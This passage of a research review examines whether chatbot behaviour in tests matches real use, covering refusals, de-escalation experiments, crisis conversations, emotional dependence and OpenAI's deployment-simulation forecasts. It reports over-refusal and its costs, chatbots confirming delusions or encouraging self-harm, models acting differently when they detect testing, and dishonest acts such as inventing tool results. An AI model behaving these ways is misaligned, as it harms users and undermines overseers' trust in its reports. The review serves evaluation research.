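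The total effect of refusals also depends on how often they happen. In the general sample, GPT-4o refused a risky opening message in 540 of 14,848 conversations. Each refusal raised the chance that the conversation ended by 7.6 percentage points, so refusals ended about 41 conversations that would otherwise have continued, or roughly three in every thousand. A role-play app whose users constantly test the limits could lose far more.

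### What people do when they stay

Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed, if anything, more likely to continue the conversation after a refusal. Much of this apparent effect came from people who sent the same request repeatedly. When Kireyev matched conversations only between different users, the estimate fell from 7.0 percentage points to 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. The outcome measure also counted blank messages as continuing the conversation, and 41% of this group's follow-ups to a refusal were blank. In 78% of the remaining follow-ups, the user retried the refused request or escalated.

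The rate across all 13 groups was also 78%, so that 78% doesn't suggest this group was unusually stubborn. The rate was even higher, at 89%, after the model had complied, because the same category includes ordinary requests for changes, such as a shorter version of a story. The individual categories are therefore more informative.

| What the user's next message did | After a refusal | After an answer |
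|---|---|---|
| Repeated, rephrased or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalated, for example with threats or manipulation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the chatbot, made small talk or did something else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

Escalation was three times as common after a refusal, and complaints were eight times as common. Only about one follow-up in ten changed the subject, the clearest sign in the table that someone had accepted the refusal and still wanted to use the chatbot. Most people who stayed kept trying to get what they had asked for. Kireyev therefore argues that the estimated losses understate the loss of satisfied users.

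Long conversations can hide failure even when the chatbot doesn't refuse. A participant in *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of everyday chatbot use, sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about 10% of what the chatbot wrote was inaccurate. A company that relied on either message counts or ratings would have classed this conversation as a success.

### Wording and users

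The ratings suggest that softer wording makes refusals more acceptable, while the logs suggest that the downside of a refusal depends heavily on who receives it. The findings are compatible because the rating studies varied the wording and the log study mostly compared models and groups of users. But they lead to different decisions. A company that has read only the rating studies might rewrite all its refusals, when most of the people receiving them will keep trying to get the answer whatever the wording.

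The logs allow one rough test of wording, a comparison of short and long refusals. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6. This fits the rating studies, but the margins of error overlap, and a long refusal isn't necessarily a gentle one.

Partial compliance is especially hard to study in logs, because a vague but cooperative reply could count as either a refusal or an answer. Of the GPT-4o mini replies in general traffic that Kireyev's main labels treated as refusals, a second AI judge classed 82% as answers. So although people rate partial compliance best, its effect on their behaviour is the least certain of any refusal style. A proper test would randomly vary the wording of refusals in a live product and record whether people ask again. That would be easier to justify than randomising whether the model refuses,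 since the company wouldn't have to grant any request it would normally turn down.

The logs are also old. The LMSYS conversations date from April to August 2023, and the latest WildChat conversations are from July 2025. Both collections come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and people testing models, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

Refusals have also changed since then. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, the kind that did worst in the Arena votes. Only 4% of replies gave users part of what they had asked for, but 39% of refusals included substantial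 help with something safer, which might make up for the blunter tone. Li and colleagues did not test how people react to these refusals.

Companies can also change which requests a model refuses without announcing it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages, and found that in August 2025 GPT-4.1 became much more likely to refuse those about Israel. A measurement of the downsides of refusals can therefore go out of date even if the product's name stays the same. Kireyev suggests repeating the measurement every few months, and estimates that labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

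Even an up-to-date figure would show only how many people left, and leaving proves neither harm nor acceptance. Some may have left because a refusal, unlike an answer, gave them nothing to follow up on. Someone who wanted help with something dangerous may have given up, as the refusal intended, or may have gone elsewhere for it. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena to model which chatbots people choose, and found that stricter refusals by commercial models allow lower-quality open models to compete for risky requests. A company can check whether the same account repeats a request in a new conversation, but its logs won't show what that person asks another chatbot.

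## Calming hostile users

In Kireyev's logs, about a fifth of the people who continued the conversation after a refusal escalated, for example by making threats. De-escalation means reducing this kind of hostility, and researchers score it by tone or by conduct. Suppose the woman with the headache starts swearing at the chatbot because it won't discuss her painkillers. Researchers could score her tone by recording whether she calms down before the conversation ends, or her conduct by recording whether she swears at the chatbot or anyone else over the next few weeks. Tone is much easier to measure before release, but online forum moderators care mainly about conduct.

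### Calming a simulated user

*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested whether written instructions could make a chatbot better at calming people. The instructions came from nonviolent communication, a method of resolving conflict by acknowledging feelings and avoiding blame. In each of 500 conversations, a language model played a user complaining about a conflict, such as one with a colleague or relative, and exchanged five turns with the chatbot. Another model then scored the change in the user's hostility from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much calmer).

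The instructions improved the average score in all nine combinations of three chatbots and three simulated users. With Llama 3.1 and the most resistant user, the share of conversations that got worse fell from 64.4% to 56.4%.

The choice of model to simulate the user affected scores far more than the instructions did. Sun and colleagues created three levels of resistance by having three different models play the user. With Llama 3.1 as the chatbot and ordinary instructions, the average score was 1.02 for the least resistant user and −0.53 for the most resistant, a gap of about 1.55 points. The new instructions added only 0.08 to 0.18. Since the researchers did not compare the simulators with angry people, a company can't use the scores to estimate how many real users would calm down.

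The simulator was also told that it might calm down or escalate depending on the chatbot, which encourages it to react to the chatbot's wording. A real user may be too angry to care about the wording, or may leave before the fifth turn. The simulated users were also complaining about other people, so the test doesn't cover someone who is angry with the chatbot. The test is still a reasonable way to choose which instructions to try on real people.

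### People as judges

Controlled studies with people have also relied on participants' impressions of a conversation. In 2023, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported an experiment in which a language model suggested more considerate wordings to people arguing online about gun control. Participants reported better conversations, but their views on guns did not change. This was early evidence that AI could improve the tone of a dispute, though only among people who had agreed to take part in one.

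More recent work has looked at counterspeech, which means replying to abusive posts instead of deleting them. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had versions of Llama 2 reply to toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The generic replies drew only on the toxic comment, while six tailored versions also drew on material such as earlier messages in the thread or the commenter's past comments. Nearly 4,800 crowd workers then rated a sample of the replies.

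One tailored version used both the thread and the commenter's history. Workers who saw only the comment and the reply thought it more likely than the generic version to persuade the commenter to be civil. Four of the other tailored versions did worse than the generic one. All four used models with extra training on online arguments, and many of their replies never asked the commenter to behave differently, so tailoring was probably not the main reason they did worse.

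The researchers had workers rate only typical replies, not the toxic ones, which made up as much as 13% of one version's output. A deployed system would post the toxic replies unless something filtered them out. The workers were also guessing how someone else would react.

### Replies to hate speech on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, measured how people who had posted hate speech on X reacted to public replies. In June and July 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one reply or none. The replies were either written by Llama 3 for the particular post or stock messages written by people. Both kinds either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of posting hate, and came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

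The analysis covered 2,664 people. The toxicity scores in the table come from Perspective, a Google tool that rates how likely a comment is to make others leave a discussion.

| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
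| AI-written for the post, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| AI-written for the post, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the stock warning significantly reduced hateful posts compared with no reply, by about one post per person. After adjustment for people's earlier behaviour, those who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the stock warning. Tailored empathy also did worse than stock empathy on toxicity, by 2.8 percentage points.

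The evidence that AI replies backfired is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Compared with no reply, the only significant harm was that people who received tailored empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post. Four of Bär and colleagues' 18 main comparisons were significant, none by a wide margin, and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment gives more reason to doubt that tailoring helps than to believe it does harm.

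The study also can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of AI authorship, because people wrote all the stock messages and AI wrote all the tailored ones. Some users may have recognised the AI's style and resented it. A survey of 500 Prolific participants showed no sign of a problem, as they recognised the AI-written messages as warnings just as often as the human-written ones.

A reply that doesn't calm a hostile user can still affect other readers. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Other users engaged less with the tweets, and engagement fell by more than 20% on those with at least ten views. A platform that wants fewer people to spread hate speech could count this as a success even if the hostile users kept posting.

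### Bots that interrupt an insult

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stranger's intervention would discourage insults on Reddit. The experiment ran from November 2019 to April 2020, before modern chatbots. Software detected insults by 26,298 users, and the researchers randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive a reply from a bot. The bot picked one of 35 replies that the researchers had written using seven strategies: apologising, appreciating, avoiding, compromising, confronting, smoothing things over, or posting a meme.

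Most of Hemphill and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults. People who received a reply were about as likely to post an insult in the following week as those who didn't. Frequent insulters who received a reply posted fewer insults, but insults made up no smaller a share of their comments, so they may just have commented less. People who had rarely insulted anyone posted slightly more insults after a reply, about 6% more for someone with none in the previous month.

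Appreciative replies, such as "I love this sub when we stay friendly", had the best results, though again mainly among frequent insulters. Each strategy reached only 258 to 509 users, and the researchers did not set out to test them individually. With seven strategies, one could easily look best by chance. A forum could try appreciation first but has little reason to expect much from it.

### A private talk after a removed comment

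A single public reply gives people no chance to explain themselves. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead offered a private conversation, which is much closer to the chats that change opinions in persuasion experiments. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, which had between 464,000 and 37 million members each. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited 7,393 people who had recently had a comment removed that Perspective also rated as toxic. Of these, 893 (12%) agreed to take part without pay.

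The researchers randomly assigned 553 of the volunteers to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the other 340 to no conversation. The first version of the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many participants became defensive or found it condescending. The second version had a more casual tone and asked about online behaviour in general. The researchers also stopped mentioning the removed comment in the invitation.

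| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Effect on the chance of having another comment removed within four weeks (points) | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| Margin of error | −13.2 to +8.4 | −8.0 to +8.5 |

Across both versions, 21% of conversations included self-reflection and 21% included hostility. Some participants thanked the chatbot or asked it how to stay out of arguments. The tone of conversations was clearly better with the second version, although the new invitation may also have attracted more agreeable people.

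Neither version detectably improved users' conduct. The researchers compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal and found no significant effect on average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, or further removals. They also found no significant effect on account suspensions, which they tracked only for the second version.

The margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest benefit, though for the second version they rule out a fall in average toxicity of more than about 0.13 SD. An effect as large as the 0.36 SD found in the open persuasion chat would therefore have been detectable, but not one as small as the 0.034 SD found in the eight-week experiment. This comparison is only rough because the effects are on different outcomes.

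### Remorse and conduct

Foote and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the good conversations were with people who had little to improve. People whose earlier comments had been more toxic were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so those who reflected may have been people who seldom offended anyway.

That can't be the whole explanation, because roughly 60% to 70% of the people who had no conversation had another comment removed within four weeks. Moderators remove comments for many reasons, but most of these volunteers evidently still had trouble following the rules.

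The low response rate is a different problem. The result applies only to the 12% who were willing to talk, and the other 88% might well be harder to reach. A chatbot that worked on volunteers would still miss most hostile users unless moderators required the conversation or gave people a reason to have it. Foote and colleagues suggest letting users reverse a ban by talking in good faith, which would bring in more people but also reward them for faking remorse.

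The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, compared with an average of seven turns in the British persuasion experiments. With the first version of the chatbot, people who sent more messages did not improve detectably more than people who sent fewer. This is only weak evidence that longer conversations would not have worked, because participants chose how long to stay.

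The most convincing explanation is that regretting a comment is much easier than behaving differently in the next argument. Some participants may have expressed remorse to please the researchers. Others probably meant it, but many already knew they were being toxic, so the chatbot told them nothing new. One described being raised to believe that "if you're not pushing back, you're losing". Someone like that has to resist the next provocation days later, with no chatbot there, which is much harder than signing a petition straight after a chat.

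It seems unlikely that some people improved while others got worse in response to the chatbot, because neither people who had reflective conversations nor people who had hostile ones changed differently from the rest.

The chatbots are now old, and a current model might get more people to reflect. That would help only if reflection improved conduct, and the second version prompted far more reflection with no sign that conduct improved. Changes that reach people when they are provoked seem more promising than a better conversation afterwards, but the experiment did not test any.

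Nobody appears to have run the same conversation under controlled conditions in a laboratory, so we can't say how much of an effect disappeared outside it. Foote and colleagues leave open whether their result differs from the persuasion studies because of the field setting, the kind of people involved or the difficulty of changing behaviour.

### Customers who want something

An angry customer usually has a reason to stay in the conversation, such as a refund. The two large field experiments in customer service also used AI differently, to suggest replies to human agents, who decided what to send.

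The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, perhaps because the AI helped agents find out why they were leaving and offer an alternative. Sentiment barely improved among customers with repeat complaints, whose anger came from recurring problems, such as failed deliveries, that a kinder message could not fix.

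*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the customer's opinion and what happened next. For four weeks in early 2024, the online retailer Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

Access to the assistant raised average customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Agents used its suggestions in only a minority of chats, so the estimated effect of using it in every chat instead of none (the complier effect) was larger, at 0.18 points. But the assistant did not detectably change the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, normally about 38%, so there was no sign that it solved more problems.

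The average also hid the assistant's effect on the best agents. Among the fifth of agents with the highest previous ratings, it lowered ratings and led more customers to contact the company again. These agents were handling several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. A company that tested it only on weaker agents would have missed this harm.

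Neither experiment studied abusive customers separately, so both are indirect evidence about calming hostility. They suggest that AI can improve the tone of a service conversation when a person remains in charge, but they can't show that a chatbot alone would do as well. The Harvard summary recommends against entirely replacing human agents, arguing that helping them works better than automation alone. But the experiment it describes didn't test that claim, because it compared agents with and without suggestions.

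The closest evidence on chatbots working without a human agent concerns customers whom a bot had already failed to help. When a human agent with AI suggestions then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and their mood worsened. Slower replies helped restore trust. A controlled study that started with the human agent would have found only that faster replies please customers. To predict how an angry customer will react, a company has to test the whole sequence, including the earlier exchange with the bot that caused the anger.

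## Distress, dependence and long conversations

A short study of ordinary volunteers can miss the harm a chatbot does to some of its users. Researchers could find thousands of hostile users by looking for insults or removed comments, but people in a suicidal crisis are much rarer in any group that researchers can recruit, and nobody could ethically put participants into that state. Other harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may take months to develop.

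### How many people in crisis a study would include

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of a chatbot's weekly users are in crisis and that one in a hundred of those users gets a harmful reply.

| | Study of 1,000 users | Service with 500 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in crisis | 1 | 500,000 |
| Expected number who get a harmful reply | 0.01 | 5,000 |

A study of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a 37% chance of including nobody in crisis. To compare two versions of the chatbot on just 100 people in crisis each, researchers would need 200,000 participants. Even if none of 1,000 people comes to harm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would be 1.5 million of the service's users.

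Estimates for ChatGPT are of the same order. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate for suicidal planning or intent still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

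OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially, because rare events are hard to count even in a complete set of logs. Suppose an automated detector catches 90% of the 500,000 people in crisis in the example and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 450,000 people correctly and about 500,000 wrongly, so counting the flags would give a rate almost twice the true one.

### When the user keeps declining help

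Researchers can study rare crises by scripting them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* reports 2,550 scripted conversations from September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. Each opened with one of 15 messages that clinicians had developed, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

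The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. A test of the first reply alone would have found almost no difference between them, but they differed widely once the user declined. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, whereas the average for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.01, meaning it almost always stopped at the first refusal. Eight chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. For all five chatbots tested in two successive versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

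Chatbots that kept recommending outside help didn't always ask about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were both persistent, but after the subject changed, Gemini asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT. The four Claude models seldom repeated the recommendation, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. The chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user from seeking it in only 2% of them. The researchers consider it an open question how persistent a chatbot should be, but they are concerned that the chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

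The script always continued, but a real person might close the chat after seeing the same hotline number for the fourth time. The script had no age, history or circumstances, and it declined in the same words in every conversation, whereas people explain themselves, soften or change their minds. The researchers used the chatbots through the API, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

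The scripted disclosures were also fairly direct. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which combined standard safety tests with an analysis of 20,000 real conversations with the therapy app Ash, found that people's language about risk was often indirect and idiosyncratic. In the script, the crisis began with the first message, whereas a real user might disclose one after weeks of talking about other things.

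### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented, a failure that single-message tests cannot detect.

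OpenAI has since tested longer conversations, and in October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several. OpenAI did not publish the starting scores, but if "50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, so these tests must have been harder than the October ones. The two sets of results therefore can't be used to measure how much safety in long conversations has improved over time.

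*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from the real conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, a total of 391,562 messages. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in having discovered faster-than-light travel. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots soon discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

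Longer conversations may not explain why this 56.4% is so far below the 99.7% in the scripted test. Most of the real chats were with GPT-4o, a much older model, and the researchers had recruited people because something had gone wrong. People whom a chatbot had steered towards help would have had less reason to take part. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much without harm. It shows that such failures happen in real use, but not how common they are or whether long conversations cause them. For instance, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may have prolonged them, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic.

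*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of frequency. The team, led from Anthropic, used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The problem usually worsened as a conversation went on.

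In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on ratings would therefore encourage the wrong behaviour. The researchers looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so a delusion that built up over months of chats could look milder than it was.

### Test scores and real traffic

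OpenAI's October 2025 report can be used to compare pre-deployment evaluations directly with ordinary use. OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and estimated how much less often ChatGPT gave undesirable replies in real traffic. The third column of the table is derived from the second.

| Area | Acceptable replies in the tests, August and October | Fall in undesirable replies in the tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
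|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27%, then 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, then 97% | 94% | About 80% |

If the traffic estimates are right, the tests overstated the improvement in two areas and slightly understated it in the other. One reason for the overstatement is that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. Such a test gives the old model a low score by design and will probably make a new model's improvement look larger than it would in typical conversations. For the same reason, a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of distressed users get an undesirable reply.

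The traffic estimates depend on finding the rare relevant conversations. They may also include the effect of other safeguards, such as moving sensitive conversations to a safer model, so they describe the whole product rather than just the model, which is what the tests describe. OpenAI published only the relative fall in undesirable replies. A fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so outsiders can't calculate how many people still get such a reply.

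The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even what counts as an undesirable reply is uncertain. Neither the tests nor the traffic estimates measure whether the person was safer afterwards.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Emotional dependence develops over many conversations, so researchers have to follow people over time. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of this dependence, a randomised trial and an analysis of ChatGPT users.

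*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so both changes could have had another cause, such as the time of year. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

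Participants who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But that adjustment weakens the result, because the voices affected how long people talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those who typed. Six minutes a day was therefore about average for someone using the engaging voice but above average for someone typing. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time loses the balance that random assignment had created between the groups.

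In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to detect emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most heavy users rarely showed any given sign, but a small minority showed it in more than half of their conversations. Heavy users were also slightly more likely than others to regard ChatGPT as a friend. The platform data included no standard measure of loneliness, so only the trial could show how loneliness changed.

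Both studies found that the heaviest users showed the most signs of dependence, and that a small group accounted for much of the emotional use. Their results differed on voice. On the platform, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, typed conversations had the most emotional content. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, so a company with only the platform logs could have wrongly blamed the voice feature for the difference.

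### Heavy users and light users

In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a required minimum, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more, so some of the heavy users were already worse off.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial state, but they could not adjust for everything that happened afterwards. If two participants begin equally lonely and one goes through a break-up in the second week, that person may talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot helped.

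The trial also had no very heavy users. Its participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, whereas some of the people Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Of the 2,539 people who joined the trial, 1,558 did not complete it, so its results may not apply to those who lost interest or had a bad experience.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and paid them to do so. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 SD and saw more people in person, although their general emotional state did not detectably change. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so a study of companionship alone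 would have missed this effect. Some reported asking friends or colleagues the questions they would have asked AI.

The heaviest ChatGPT users did not gain the most from stopping, although people with older accounts gained more than those with newer ones. If time spent with ChatGPT were the main cause of loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most, so the link between heavy use and loneliness in the earlier trial may partly reflect what kind of people become heavy users. The evidence is not conclusive, because people estimated their own daily use, and poor estimates could hide a real relationship.

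The effect of stopping may be biased. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. They had also agreed beforehand to stop in exchange for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might have refused. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

### What one session misses

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared a month of conversations with a single one. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

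In the first session of the longer trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, though most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Those who had used warm versions also became 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, whereas a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on that interest a month later. A one-session study would have overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed people's attachment to it.

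After four weeks, the warm versions of the chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health (margin of error ±0.05 SD), loneliness or social connection. But 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. These people were not clinically dependent, and because the trial studied the general population, it can't show how the same chatbot would affect someone already in crisis.

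Longer studies don't always find more harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Trials that assign conversation topics can also overstate how often people seek emotional support from chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that in a 28-day ChatGPT trial, emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics, but 9.6% among those free to choose. As its title suggests, people told to confide in a chatbot may benefit less than those who want to, so such trials could also understate how much these conversations help.

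All these trials lasted about a month or less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But participants chose how much to use the service, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light ChatGPT users. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

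## Whether the model behaves in tests as it does after release

Tests of a model alone can mislead for three reasons, even though a company has more control over its model than over how its users behave. The prompts may be unlike the ones users send, as in the crisis tests that OpenAI built around its models' past failures. The tested system may lack parts of the product, such as its hidden instructions or web search. And the model may detect that it is being tested (called evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

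### Replaying real conversations

In July 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which is meant to avoid both unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Suppose the woman with the headache talked to GPT-5.2 last winter, and OpenAI wants to know how its next model, GPT-5.4, would answer people like her. The method has five steps.

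1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations and pick user messages from them at random. If one of hers comes up, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
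4. Have another model grade every reply for each behaviour on the list, such as presenting a guess as certain. If 30 replies in 100,000 do this, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. Then freeze the forecast and the grading instructions.
5. After release, apply the same grading to GPT-5.4's real replies and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues applied this to 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the behaviours were types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The sample left out business customers, people who had not let OpenAI use their data, and conversations that had attached files or took place in ChatGPT's temporary mode. People may well choose temporary mode for subjects they find sensitive, so the forecasts could be least representative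 of conversations where a bad reply matters most.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing difficult-prompt tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time.

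Those percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation predicted 12 of them correctly and the difficult prompts seven. Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had scored 0.0% unsafe on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. When smaller changes are included, the simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin, with 20 of 27 cases right compared with 16 for the difficult prompts.

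Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is also less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2.

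These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
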